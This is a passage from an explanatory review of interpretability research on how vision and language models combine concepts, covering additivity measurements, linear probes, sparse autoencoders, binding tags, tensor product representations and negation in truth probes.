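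Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation and expect it to hold only approximately in practice. They also give examples of activations from which linear readouts can classify every combination perfectly, even though a sum of parts explains as little as 32% of the variance. The theorem is best read as describing the ideal case, and it does not imply that a probe that is accurate on new combinations must be reading an additive layer.

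The theorem also rules out superposition among the concepts it covers, because k perpendicular differences need k dimensions. This is compatible with the results of Garg and colleagues, who fit many more concepts into a layer by assuming that only a few are active at once. The theorem applies when every combination can occur, including the one with all the concepts present. That condition suits a few attributes that every picture has, such as size and position, better than the thousands of concepts that are absent from most pictures.

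### How additive pretrained models are

To find out how close real models come, the same paper tested CLIP and SigLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, and DINO models, which learn from images alone. It used three data sets with known properties. The first has 39,168 rendered pictures of animals that vary in background, size and texture. The second has 180,000 pictures of simple shapes with six varying properties, and the third has 64,800 photographs of real objects with seven varying properties.

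The researchers subtracted the overall mean from the activations, then averaged the activations of all images that share a concept value, such as "red". For each image, they added up the averages for its values and compared the sum with the actual activation. The R² score is the share of the variance that these sums explain. Before computing it, they kept only the directions that linear probes for the concepts use, and rescaled them to equal variance. Without this rescaling, one dominant concept can inflate the score. In one of their illustrations, activations with no information about the second of two concepts score 0.991 without rescaling and 0.564 with it.

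The pretrained models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and a network with random weights scored between 0.12 and 0.42, depending on the data set. Every pretrained model scored higher than the random network on each data set. These data sets have exactly one image per combination, so the unexplained half of the variance comes from interactions, meaning that the effect of "red" on the activation depends on what else is in the picture. The unexplained variance was spread over many directions, with none dominant.

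Directions for different concepts were also partly perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.09 to 0.12. The average was about 0.54 between values of the same concept, and 0.32 between different concepts in the random network.

The researchers next trained linear probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on unseen ones. On all three data sets, models with a higher R² had higher accuracy. This pattern held for training shares from 0.1% to 99.9%, although it flattened on the shapes and the photographs, where most models were close to perfect. This is only a correlation across models, because the researchers did not change a model's additivity to see whether its accuracy also changed. A model that represents the concepts more clearly overall could have both a higher R² and higher accuracy.

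A further test came closer to testing the models themselves, because it replaced trained probes with CLIP-style text prompts such as "A picture of" followed by the noun. It used 3,243 pictures that pair adjectives and nouns in unusual ways and were unlikely to be in the models' training data. More additive models were again more accurate, but the geometry was less distinct. In one CLIP model, the average cosine was 0.07 between nouns and adjectives, 0.10 among nouns and 0.14 among adjectives.

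### Networks that never saw the combination

In an earlier paper, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), the same three researchers, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, withheld combinations of two concepts from networks during training. Each concept had n values, and each value appeared in training with exactly k values of the other concept, so the network saw nk of the n² combinations. They trained an image network, ResNet-50, from scratch to name the value of each concept through two linear readouts. The data sets included coloured handwritten digits, rendered objects and a new set of abstract shapes.

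The networks were trained on six of the nine possible combinations of two concepts, each with three values. They were almost perfect on those six combinations and often poor on the other three. Accuracy at naming coloured digits fell by about 78%. But in every data set, the networks still recognised at least one of the two concepts fairly well in unseen combinations. Accuracy for the orientation of the abstract shapes fell by only 3%.

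To test whether more data would help, the researchers quadrupled the number of training images while using only three combinations, one per value. Accuracy on unseen combinations stayed 60% to 80% below accuracy on familiar ones. This is weak evidence about data in general, because each digit appeared in only one colour. The two labels always agreed, so the network could not learn from any number of such images which property was the digit and which was the colour. A fairer test on photographs used six of the nine combinations, which do distinguish the two concepts, and more images still did not help.

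Training on more combinations greatly improved accuracy on unseen ones. On coloured digits with ten values per concept, accuracy rose from 66.0% to 95.1% when the share of combinations in training increased from 40% to 80%, with 60,000 training images in both cases. A vision transformer, a different kind of network, improved from 71.0% to 94.5%.

The researchers then looked inside the networks. They fitted linear probes to examples of all the combinations, including those withheld from the network, and measured how additive the activations were:

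| Combinations in training | Probe fitted to all combinations | Network on unseen combinations | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Below 80% | About chance | Concepts entangled |
| 25–75% | About 100% | 60–80% | Partial, rising with coverage |
| Over 75% | About 100% | Above 90% on most data sets | R² above 0.8 |

In the middle range, a linear probe could decode both concepts almost perfectly, but the network's own linear readout often failed on new combinations. Weights that would have worked existed, but training on only some of the combinations did not find them. A probe fitted to every combination can therefore show that a concept is decodable without showing that a readout fitted to fewer combinations would transfer. *Scaling Can Lead to Compositional Generalization* (Redhardt et al., 2025) found that when networks generalise on compositional tasks, a linear readout can decode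 a task's parts from their activations. It also reports that linear decodability correlates with the failures of text-to-image models to combine known concepts. The two results are consistent if linear decodability usually accompanies generalisation but does not guarantee it.

The absolute accuracies are optimistic because Uselis and colleagues chose the training checkpoint that scored best on the test combinations. They did this deliberately to favor the networks, which strengthens the evidence from failures but weakens the evidence from successes.

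### Two combinations per value

If the activations are exactly additive, very little training data is needed. The 2025 paper proves that two combinations per value are enough for a linear classifier that is right on all the others, provided that the vectors of the two concepts are linearly independent of each other. Suppose the training data contain red circles, red squares, blue squares, blue triangles, green triangles and green circles. Red triangles are missing, but their activation follows from the others:

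red triangle = red square − blue square + blue triangle.

The square and blue terms cancel. Chains of this kind yield every missing combination, and with ten values per concept they require only 20 of the 100 combinations. In practice, the researchers average the activations for each training combination, solve the resulting equations for each value's vector, and classify a new image by comparing its activation with these vectors.

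They applied this method to four pretrained models. All four were over 90% accurate on the background of the animal pictures. CLIP did best on colour, while DINOv2 did best on shape, size and orientation. Exact additivity would require perfect accuracy on every concept, which no model achieved. Accuracy also varied by concept within one model, so no single score describes how well a model's concepts combine.

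Ordinary probes on the same kinds of models also improved with coverage. The next table gives the accuracy on unseen combinations of the abstract shapes for a linear probe and for a nonlinear one with two hidden layers, each fitted to 25% or 93% of the combinations:

| Model | Linear, 25% coverage | Linear, 93% coverage | Nonlinear, 25% coverage | Nonlinear, 93% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 59% | 79% | 55% | 82% |
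| DINO ResNet-50 | 60% | 80% | 67% | 92% |
| DINO ViT-Large | 68% | 86% | 70% | 95% |
| CLIP ViT-Large | 61% | 76% | 64% | 84% |

With 50% and 75% of the combinations, accuracy is between the 25% and 93% results for every model and both probes. The models do not change with coverage, so the improvement comes from the data used to fit the probe. At 93% coverage, the nonlinear probe beats the linear one by 8 to 12 percentage points on the DINO and CLIP models, so these activations contain information about the shapes that a weighted sum misses. At 25%, the advantage is only 2 to 7 points, and on the ImageNet model the nonlinear probe is worse. A more flexible probe therefore does not make up for a lack of varied combinations. The linear probe's errors at 93% may not all be compositional, since some shapes could be hard to read linearly in any combination.

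### Concept vectors found without labels

Unlike probes, which are given labelled concepts, unsupervised methods have to find the concepts themselves. In 2024, Stein and colleagues tested whether the concept vectors these methods find can be added together. One of their data sets shows single objects in three colours and three shapes. For reference, they averaged the CLIP activations of all images with a given concept, such as all red objects. They compared these label-based vectors with vectors from principal component analysis, k-means clustering, non-negative matrix factorisation and dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs.

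The compositionality score measures how well the vectors for an image's true concepts reconstruct its activation. For a red sphere, only the "red" and "sphere" vectors are used, with non-negative weights chosen to bring their weighted sum as close as possible to the activation. The score is the average remaining distance, so lower is better. On the coloured objects, the labelled vectors scored 3.16 and random vectors 4.93. Dictionary learning scored 3.37, k-means 3.47 and principal component analysis 3.68. Dictionary learning therefore closed about 88% of the gap between the random and labelled vectors' scores.

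A separate test measures how well a linear model can predict a combination from the image's similarity to each part. On simple rendered objects, the labelled vectors reached a mean average precision of 1.00, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.98 for principal component analysis and 0.89 for dictionary learning. The gap was wider on photographs of birds labelled by colour and size, where the labelled vectors scored 0.81 and the four unsupervised methods scored 0.63 to 0.66. The paper concludes that existing methods fail to find compositional concepts, but these results support that conclusion less strongly for simple rendered objects than for photographs.

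Stein and colleagues noticed that the labelled colour vectors were nearly perpendicular to the shape vectors, while vectors for two colours were not perpendicular to each other. Their own method, Compositional Concept Extraction, builds this pattern in:

1. Look for a small subspace in which the activations fall into clear clusters, alternating between adjusting the subspace and reassigning the clusters.
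2. Take the cluster centres as the values of one attribute, such as red, green and blue.
3. Remove the subspace from all the activations and repeat the search for the next attribute.

Removing each subspace makes every attribute found later perpendicular to it, so a vector for "sphere" cannot have any component along the vector for "red". The user must specify in advance how many attributes to look for and how many values each has.

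On the coloured objects, the method almost reproduced the labelled vectors, with an average cosine of 0.99 against 0.75 for dictionary learning. On the bird photographs, it also had the best compositionality score, but it predicted combinations no better than the older methods, at 0.65. In the full set of bird photographs, it found an unlabelled concept, birds held in a hand. Adding its vector to the one for white birds picked out white birds in hands.

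The compositionality score rewards any vectors that lie close to the data, whether or not they match the labels. This weakness is visible in a third data set, of true and false statements processed by a language model, where k-means and dictionary learning scored slightly better than the labelled vectors. The calculation also takes each input's true concepts as given, so it tests the directions but not whether an encoder would activate the right ones. The vectors came from data that included all the combinations.

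Stein and colleagues prove that perpendicular averages arise even if every combination has its own independent random vector, as long as there are many dimensions. In that case the vectors for "red circle" and "red square" have nothing in common, and a sum of parts would explain only about 18% of the variance in a ten-by-ten grid. The small cosines in CLIP and DINO therefore count as evidence of reusable parts only alongside the R² scores.

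### Sparse autoencoders on image models

Uselis and colleagues cite several studies of SAEs on CLIP-like models and DINOv2. These studies looked at whether latents respond to single concepts, how they change when a model adapts to a new task, and which latents different tasks use. Answering these questions does not require testing on withheld combinations.

The additivity measurements suggest that separate latents for colour, shape and size would explain only about half of the relevant variance in these models. If so, an SAE could reduce its reconstruction loss by also modelling the other half, for example with composite latents. It might need many of them, since the unexplained variance has no dominant directions. A fair test would fit the SAE to part of the grid, confirm that its "red" latent tracks the red objects in that part, and check whether the latent is also active on the withheld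 red objects.

A different approach is to give the SAE the labels. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues, 2026) did this with Stable Diffusion 3.5, a text-to-image model. It used the model's text representation, which is roughly 1.3 million numbers per prompt. The 1,500 prompts described a person's hair colour, eye colour, pose, location and the object in their hand, and certain pairs of concepts never occurred together.

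Each concept gets a block of ten entries in the sparse code. The labels set the block to zero for prompts without the concept, and all prompts with the concept share the same learned values. Training adjusts these values and a linear decoder to reconstruct each prompt's representation. It needs no sparsity penalty because the labels already determine which entries are active.

The researchers tested new combinations using prompts about a brown-haired person with blue eyes, in settings where the training prompts had no blond person with blue eyes. They replaced the "brown hair" block with the "blond hair" block, decoded the result and generated a picture. They inspected just over 50 pictures by eye. The hair colour had changed correctly in all of them, though other parts of the picture sometimes changed too.

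The intervention worked on unseen combinations, but the case was an easy one. El Harzli and colleagues suggest that hair colour may be easily accessible in the prompt's representation. The hair colour is also the second word in every prompt they print, so the change may be concentrated in one place. They do not compare the method with a simpler one, such as adding the average difference between "blond" and "brown" prompts. The image generator was presumably trained on many images of blond people with blue eyes, so the experiment tests the decoder rather than the generator's ability to combine concepts.

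The labels also remove most of what makes the problem hard for an ordinary SAE. The model cannot form a composite latent for "blond hair and blue eyes" because the design has no block for it. A concept's ten values never vary, so its block adds the same vector to the output every time. This makes the model equivalent to a linear regression of the prompt representations on a list of which concepts are present. Enlarging the blocks would not let this version represent anything new, although the researchers propose it as a way to separate concepts more finely.

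The method cannot discover a concept missing from its list, as the researchers acknowledge. It also does not identify the concepts in a new activation, because they trained no encoder. They describe how to add one, but its output is multiplied by a mask made from the labels, so it could encode only activations whose concepts are already labeled.

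## Logical combinations, and which property belongs to which thing

Most of the vision tests above used pictures of a single object, which a list of concepts can fully describe. A list is not enough for a picture of a red circle and a blue square, because the same four concepts also describe a blue circle and a red square. Some logical functions cause a similar problem. For example, whether a sentence is true depends jointly on the claim it makes and on whether it contains "not". Adding up directions for the parts is not enough in either case. Networks often handle both, so they must represent something besides the sum, and a probe or an SAE may miss this extra information.

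### Products and tags

In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed tensor product representations, which multiply the vectors of things that belong together and then add up the results. This keeps a red circle and a blue square distinct from a blue circle and a red square. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) explains the scheme in terms of roles and fillers. For example, in a fraction, the number 3 can be the filler and "numerator" its role. Similarly, "circle" and "square" can be roles, with "red" and "blue" as their fillers.

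Suppose red is (1, 0) and blue is (0, 1) in a space for colours, and circle is (1, 0) and square is (0, 1) in a separate space for shapes. The product of a colour and a shape is a two-by-two table, with a row for each colour and a column for each shape. A red circle and a blue square together give 1s in the top left and bottom right corners, while a blue circle and a red square give 1s in the other two. Multiplying the table by the circle vector returns the circle's colour. The colours can be recovered even if the shape vectors aren't perpendicular. According to *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), suitable vectors for reading out the fillers (here, the colours) always exist if the role vectors (here, the shapes) are linearly independent.

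With these simple vectors, the cells of the table are the same as the units for colour-shape pairs described earlier. An ordinary linear probe on such a layer can detect red triangles only if its training data contained some. A probe with the same product structure as the table might not need those examples. It would learn one vector for each colour and one for each shape, and score a pair by multiplying the table by both, so it could learn "red" from red circles and "triangle" from blue triangles. An SAE would probably learn one latent per pair, which would accurately describe this layer.

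A network can also bind concepts with fewer resources by adding a tag to each one. It adds a tag t₁ to "red" and "circle" and a different tag t₂ to "blue" and "square", and concepts with the same tag belong together. This requires a separate activation for each concept. If the network added everything into one vector, the tags would contribute 2t₁ + 2t₂ to both pictures, and the binding would be lost again. Language models can use such tags because they compute a separate activation for each word.

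### An additive address in a small transformer

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, trained a two-layer transformer to look up facts, then compared what probes and SAEs found in it. *Investigating Relational Composition*, a participant's write-up of what appears to be the same project, gives more details. Each prompt lists five to eight facts, each linking two entities by a relation, such as "Alice lives in Paris". A query then gives the first entity and the relation, and the network has to return the second entity. It learned to do this with 100% accuracy.

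At the end of each fact, one part of the first layer writes an address, which encodes the first entity and the relation. Another part writes the payload, which is the answer. The second layer compares the query with all the addresses and copies the payload stored with the matching address.

A linear probe decoded the full address with 100% accuracy. To find out how the network builds it, the researchers averaged the address vectors for each of 1,000 entity-relation pairs and compared them with a sum:

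address ≈ μ + u(entity) + v(relation),

where μ is the same for all pairs. The sum explained 99.8% of the variance. A sum is enough here because each fact has an activation of its own, so the parts of different facts don't mix.

The network also uses these addresses. After copying a matching address onto the wrong fact, the researchers found that the network no longer clearly favoured either answer. When they also corrupted the original address, the network favoured the wrong fact's answer by about the same margin as it had previously favoured the right one.

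The researchers then trained SAEs with 1,024 latents, eight of them active on average. Replacing the activations with the SAEs' reconstructions did not reduce the network's accuracy, but the SAEs had no clean latents for the full addresses. After the first layer's outputs had been combined, the best latent for each full address had an average F1 of only 0.195. The researchers present this as something that SAEs miss, and link it to what Wattenberg and Viégas call dark matter, relational information that a network contains but that feature-finding tools systematically miss.

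But if an address is the sum of an entity and a relation, an ideal SAE should have separate latents for the two and none for the pair, so it would also score low on full addresses. The numbers in the write-up suggest 100 entities and 10 relations. A perfect latent for "Alice" would then be active on all ten of Alice's addresses, and only a tenth of its activity would be correct for any one of them. If all pairs are equally common, that gives an F1 of about 0.18, close to the reported 0.195. The low score is therefore not evidence against the SAE.

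The separate scores for entities and relations are more informative. In the output of the component that writes the addresses, the best latents had an average F1 of 0.585 for entities and 0.778 for relations. If the SAE had learned one latent per pair, these scores would have been about 0.18 and 0.02. Its latents therefore matched individual entities and relations much better than pairs, but imperfectly. A latent with an F1 of 0.585 and no false alarms would be active on only about 41% of its entity's facts.

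So the SAE did worse than the probe, but by less than the joint score suggests. The training setup may partly explain the gap. An address has only two parts, so a budget of eight active latents leaves plenty of room to split those parts up. The parts also seem to have nearly constant strengths, and as the colour example showed, SAE training then does little to favour parts over other exact codes. The write-up reports no runs with a smaller budget and no test on withheld pairs.

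A network can also encode order without extra directions. *Order by Scale* describes a small transformer that represents the order of two items by how strongly it weights each one in a sum. For example, 2a + b could mean "a, then b", and a + 2b could mean "b, then a". An SAE with one latent for each item would have both latents active in both cases, so a researcher who only checks which latents are active would conclude that the order is missing. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* reports that SAEs trained on this kind of network learned latents whose activation strengths correspond to the order.

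### Binding tags in language models

The best-known evidence for tags in pretrained models comes from Feng and Steinhardt's *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023). They gave LLaMA models short texts that place two people in the capitals of different countries, such as Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city Bob lives in. They hypothesized that the activation at "France" is the sum of a vector for France and a tag for the first pair, and that the activation at "Alice" contains a matching tag.

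To test this, they estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over 500 examples. They then added it to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the tags without changing the countries. Accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.00 for questions about the first person and from 1.00 to 0.03 for the second, so the model almost always gave the other person's answer. Swapping the people's tags had the same effect. Swapping both the countries' and the people's tags restored accuracy to at least 0.97, as expected if all that matters is which tags match. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

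The tags also carried over between tasks. In a version with three people, tags taken from texts about coloured shapes gave an accuracy of 0.71, compared with 0.88 for the task's own tags and 0.33 for guessing. Tags from short biographies gave only 0.47. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task for which the model used a different mechanism.

Tags make binding hard for a linear probe to detect, even when the tags are easy to read. With two pairs, a person and a country belong together if both have the first tag or both have the second. This is the same kind of function as exclusive-or, so a readout can compute it by multiplying the two activations but not by taking a weighted sum of them. Attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information between words, also compares activations through products.

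*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) later tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. Retrieval by position worked well for items near the beginning or end of the text but became unreliable in the middle. The models supplemented it with a lexical mechanism, which finds an item through the word bound to it, and a reflexive one, which points directly to the item. A probe for position tags fitted on texts with two or three pairs might therefore fail on longer texts.

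In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) found a counterpart to the small transformer's additive address in two pretrained models, Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B. Their texts describe several people or objects with several relations each, such as where someone was born and where they live now. They numbered the entities and the relations in order of appearance, then fitted a linear regression to predict each answer word's entity and relation numbers from the activation at that word. Two to five dimensions were enough for a very good fit. When plotted in the two main dimensions, the activations formed a grid, with entities along one direction and relations along the other.

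The models use this grid to answer questions. Shifting an activation by one step along the relation direction made the original answer less likely and the answer for the next relation more likely. Disturbing the grid reduced accuracy, while disturbing random directions had little or no effect.

The readout also worked on unusual combinations. In one test, the text implied either that a CEO was male and a nurse female, or the reverse. It identified which person a gender belonged to with 0.95 accuracy when the text matched the stereotype and 0.94 when it did not, so it did not depend on which properties usually occur together.

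A readout fitted on one subject, such as cities, worked less well on others. Dai and colleagues improved its performance by adding a correction vector to the activations, and concluded that the grid keeps a consistent structure across subjects but changes position. The improvement is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because their main analysis computed a separate correction for each cell of the grid, using the known entity and relation numbers. Such corrections would align the cells' averages whatever structure the grids had. Using them to classify a new activation would also require knowing its cell in advance.

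### Who did what to whom

A sentence can also bind people to roles. "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "the lawyer treated the doctor" contain the same words but describe different events. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether linear probes and a sparse readout can distinguish such sentences in three language models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. They varied the word order and the grammatical construction so that neither would reveal the roles. They also tested each probe on a pair of people absent from its training data.

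Linear probes on the full activations were almost perfect, so they carried over to new pairs of people. The sparse readout was close to chance, and worse than a random subspace of the same size. This readout rebuilds the activation from a few directions in a large dictionary, as an SAE does, but its dictionary is fixed in advance and has one direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. Each word's direction is the one that, on average, most directly makes the model produce that word.

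The result makes sense because the two sentences describe the same people and action, and no single word in the dictionary means "the doctor did it". The readout also covers only about 6% to 7% of the variance in the activations. Its failure is therefore evidence against dictionaries made of word directions, but weaker evidence about SAEs, which can learn a direction for any property that helps reconstruction.

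Removing the ten most active word directions from the activation damaged role assignment in Gemma-3-27B-IT but had no specific effect on it in the other two models. In those two, role assignment seems to depend on information that the sparse readout doesn't cover.

### Binding in image models

CLIP compresses an entire picture or caption into one vector, so it cannot separate objects by giving each its own activation. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) first confirmed a known weakness in how CLIP matches pictures to captions. Given a picture of two coloured objects, CLIP had to choose between the right caption and one with the colours swapped. Its accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.56 on three data sets, where guessing gives 0.50.

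Linear probes were then fitted separately to the picture vectors and the caption vectors. One probe predicted the colour of the cube, another the colour of the sphere, and so on, with 95% to 99% accuracy on pictures and 99% to 100% on captions. Both sets of vectors therefore contained the information about which colour belongs to which object, but in forms that did not match each other. Applying a single linear map to the caption vectors raised the accuracy of caption matching from 0.58 to 0.95 on simple shapes.

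The paper says that its test data contain unseen compositions, but only the pairings of coloured objects seem to be new, such as a red cube with a blue sphere. A probe that names the colour of cubes could hardly learn to answer "red" without red cubes in its training data. The researchers say that their test measures only binding, not generalisation to new combinations.

A probe that detected only which two colours were in the picture could reach 50% accuracy by picking one, so the 12% expected from guessing among all eight colours is too low a baseline. Probes on encoders trained to recognise colours without associating them with objects still reached 66% for pictures and 85% for captions. CLIP's results are well above both figures. With more objects in the picture, accuracy fell from about 90% to about 60%.

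*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) explains how a single vector can contain information about which property belongs to which object. It finds that CLIP's vector for a scene is roughly a sum of one vector per object. These object vectors explained up to 84% of the variance for pictures and 92% for captions. The vector for a red cube contains more than the sum of a "red" vector and a "cube" vector. Subtracting the vectors for all the individual concepts from the picture vectors left probes unable to name the concepts, but reduced their accuracy at identifying objects only from 0.96 to 0.85. Subtracting the object vectors reduced it to 0.01.

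Each object vector therefore has a component that is specific to its combination. To find out whether CLIP builds this component by a general rule, the researchers trained small networks to predict the scene vectors from lists of the objects' colours and shapes. They tested the predictions on scenes containing only combinations withheld from training. A probe could usually recover the individual concepts from the predicted vectors, with over 80% accuracy once the training data covered more than 30% of the combinations, but accuracy never exceeded 20% for the objects in pictures.

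This limits what any readout can do with CLIP's image vectors. Apparently, we can predict little of the specific component for red spheres from how CLIP represents red cubes, blue cubes and blue spheres. A probe for "red sphere" therefore needs examples of red spheres, even though a probe for "red" can work on new objects. An SAE with latents for whole objects would correctly reflect how CLIP represents them.

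Models that use a single vector can avoid this limitation. The same researchers trained small transformers from scratch on lists of synthetic objects, with up to two objects per scene. When there were 400 possible objects, the networks needed to train on about half of them before they reliably recognised the rest. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was enough in most cases. A formula that multiplies the vectors of the concepts, much as Smolensky proposed, approximated the vectors of the networks that generalised well. Across about 500 trained networks, those that fitted the formula better also recognised new objects better. The formula failed almost completely to approximate CLIP's vectors.

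Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure binding in bits. Let F list which features are in a scene, O list which objects are in it, and Z be the activation. The binding information beyond the features is

I(O; Z | F) = H(O | F) − H(O | Z, F),

where H is the remaining uncertainty. If the red circle with a blue square and the swapped version are equally likely, knowing the features leaves one bit of uncertainty. A plain sum of concept directions provides none of that bit, while a tensor product provides all of it.

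In vision transformers, the vector that summarises the whole picture contained less than half of the binding information. Most of the information it did contain was quadratic, meaning that a probe has to multiply entries of the vector to read it. This is compatible with the near-perfect linear probes on CLIP, because those only had to name the colour of one given object out of two, while this probe had to determine every object in a scene with several. When Huang and colleagues let a probe use the vectors for all the patches of the picture, it recovered the binding almost perfectly.

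Vision transformers may bind image patches by nearness as much as by object. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) reports that a probe can reliably tell whether two patches belong to the same object, but does not establish that the models rely on this information in later tasks. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) shows that, for both linear and more flexible probes, the signal weakens as the patches get further apart, even for objects of the same size. The signal never disappeared completely, but a probe labelled "same object" evidently also measures distance.

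### Negation and exclusive-or

Probes for truth had a similar problem with labels. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested probes trained to separate true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. Probes trained only on statements without "not" did poorly on negated statements, such as "Paris is not in Germany".

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) offered an explanation in *Truth is Universal*. They found that two directions, rather than one, separate true statements from false ones. In simplified form, the activation is

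h ≈ μ + τg + τpq,

where τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction g represents truth in general. The direction q also separates true from false, but it points the opposite way for negated statements.

If the training data contain only plain statements, p is always +1, and the probe cannot distinguish g from q, so it learns a mixture such as g + q. Suppose the two directions are perpendicular, with g of length 1 and q of length 1.5. A true plain statement then scores 1 + 2.25 = 3.25, and the probe classifies it correctly. A true negated statement scores 1 − 2.25 = −1.25, so the probe classifies it as false. If the training data include both kinds of statement, the probe can learn g alone.

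The direction q can be interpreted as representing whether the claim without "not" is true, since the product τp is +1 exactly when that claim is true. For example, "Paris is not in Germany" is true because "Paris is in Germany" is false, so τp is −1. A probe that relies on q may therefore be correctly detecting whether Paris is in Germany. Its answers on negated statements then count as errors because the researcher labelled the probe's output "truth".

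The product τp is also an exclusive-or-type function of truth and negation, so the network must have computed it before the probe read it. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (Marks, 2024) reported that linear probes could read the exclusive-or of many pairs of features from a language model, including pairs with no obvious use. As described earlier, a linear probe could not do this if the layer had only one direction per feature. One possible explanation is that a wide layer with non-linearities produces many such combinations as a side effect.

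Marks pointed out that this makes it surprising that probes generalise at all. If a network represents both A and the exclusive-or of A and B, and B never varies in the training data, a probe can predict the labels perfectly from either one. A probe that relies on the exclusive-or will fail when B changes. Whether a probe relies on A or on the exclusive-or depends on how strongly the network represents each, just as the truth probe's errors depended on the lengths of g and q.

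### Black or white, mine or yours

The clearest case of a probe with the wrong labels comes from Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white pieces on 64 squares. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a transformer called OthelloGPT to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board. Non-linear probes could read the state of the board from its activations, but linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" did poorly, so the network seemed to represent the board non-linearly.

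A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg labelled each piece as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Linear probes worked with these labels, and reached 99% accuracy in a replication reported in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026).

Given whose turn it is, the black/white labels and the mine/yours labels contain the same information, but only the mine/yours labels are linear in this network. A black piece is "mine" when black is to move and "yours" when white is to move, so whether a piece is black is an exclusive-or-type function of whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is. A direction for "mine" indicates black on half the moves and white on the other half, which makes it of little use to a probe for "black" fitted on all the moves. A probe fitted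 only on black's turns would work well on those turns but misclassify most of the pieces on white's turns.

A failed linear probe can mean that the network lacks the information, that it does not encode the information linearly, or that the researcher tested for a concept slightly different from the one the network represents. Accuracy alone does not distinguish these cases. Trying other labels can help, but with enough attempts, some set may fit by chance or because of some property of the data. Interventions are a useful check. Lee and colleagues changed the activation so that a square appeared to hold a different piece, and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had almost no errors, even after changes to several squares at once, although the researchers tuned the strength of the changes separately for each example.

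The linear probes use a separate direction for each of three labels on each of 64 squares, 192 in total, and nothing in them indicates that "D4 is mine" and "E4 is mine" have anything in common. The researchers therefore also trained a tensor product probe, which has one vector for each square and one for each label. It was as accurate as the linear probes with about 58% as many parameters. Compressing the linear probes to the same number of parameters reduced their accuracy to 85%.

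The vectors for the squares also reflected the layout of the board. About 60% of the vectors nearest to each square's vector belonged to adjacent squares, far more than in control experiments with random codes. Multiplying the square and label vectors nearly reproduced the original 192 linear directions, so those directions can be seen as products of a smaller set of vectors. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network stores the board this way.

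Such a probe could in principle read a combination of square and label that was missing from its training data, but the researchers did not test this. The probe also works only if the person training it already knows which parts to look for. An SAE can be trained without that knowledge, but it has no way to represent the fact that two latents share a square or a label. The researchers suggest that some SAE latents in other models may be products of this kind.

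## Sparse autoencoder latents when words and ideas are combined

Adding an adjective before a noun switches off many of the noun's SAE latents in language models. Researchers often treat an SAE's active latents as a list of the concepts in a text. If they were such a list, "yellow shovel" should keep most of the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow", because a yellow shovel is still a shovel. The SAEs may be the cause of the mismatch, but the language model may also represent "shovel" differently when it follows "yellow".

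### Adding adjectives to a noun

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this prediction on synthetic activations and then on language models. In the synthetic data, the concepts had nearly perpendicular directions, and each was active at strength 1 in a random fifth of the inputs. The researchers trained ReLU SAEs on these data and recorded which latents were active for one concept, for another, and for the two together. Ideally, the pair activates every latent that either concept activates alone, and no others.

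With 10 to 100 concepts in 50 dimensions, the overlap between the actual and the ideal set was typically between 0.8 and 1, where 1 means the sets are identical. With up to 5,000 concepts in 1,000 dimensions, narrow SAEs did badly but wide ones did well, sometimes even with fewer latents than concepts.

A high overlap does not prove that each concept has its own latent. An SAE that activated the same latents on every input would score 1, the maximum, and Bolik and colleagues warn that very narrow SAEs may score well for a similar reason. In addition, the synthetic activation for a pair is exactly the sum of the activations for its parts, which may not be true in a language model.

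For the language models, the researchers wrote 200 sequences of sentences. Each sequence starts with a bare noun, as in "This is a shovel", then adds adjectives, up to five in total, for properties such as colour, size and condition. The lost-latent rate is the share of latents active on the bare noun that are inactive on the same noun when it has adjectives. If "shovel" activates 50 latents on its own and 20 of them are inactive in "yellow shovel", the rate is 40%.

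The researchers tested five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, as well as GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B. The lost-latent rate was typically between 20% and 60%. With one adjective, it was lowest in the early layers and levelled off at about 50% in the deeper ones. Going from one adjective to five added roughly 20 percentage points, and the first adjective usually had the largest effect.

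The rate is a limited measure of composition. It counts a barely active latent as much as a strong one, so losing 40% of the latents could mean losing much less of the information. It also does not show whether latents for "yellow" become active on the noun, which is the other half of the prediction.

Bolik and colleagues point out that a TopK SAE cannot fulfil the prediction. It always has exactly k active latents, so a new one can become active only if an old one switches off. If k is 32 and "yellow" adds three latents to the noun, the noun must lose three of its own, or about 9%. The GPT-2 SAEs in the study are TopK SAEs, so the TopK rule causes at least part of their loss.

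### What happened to the lost latents

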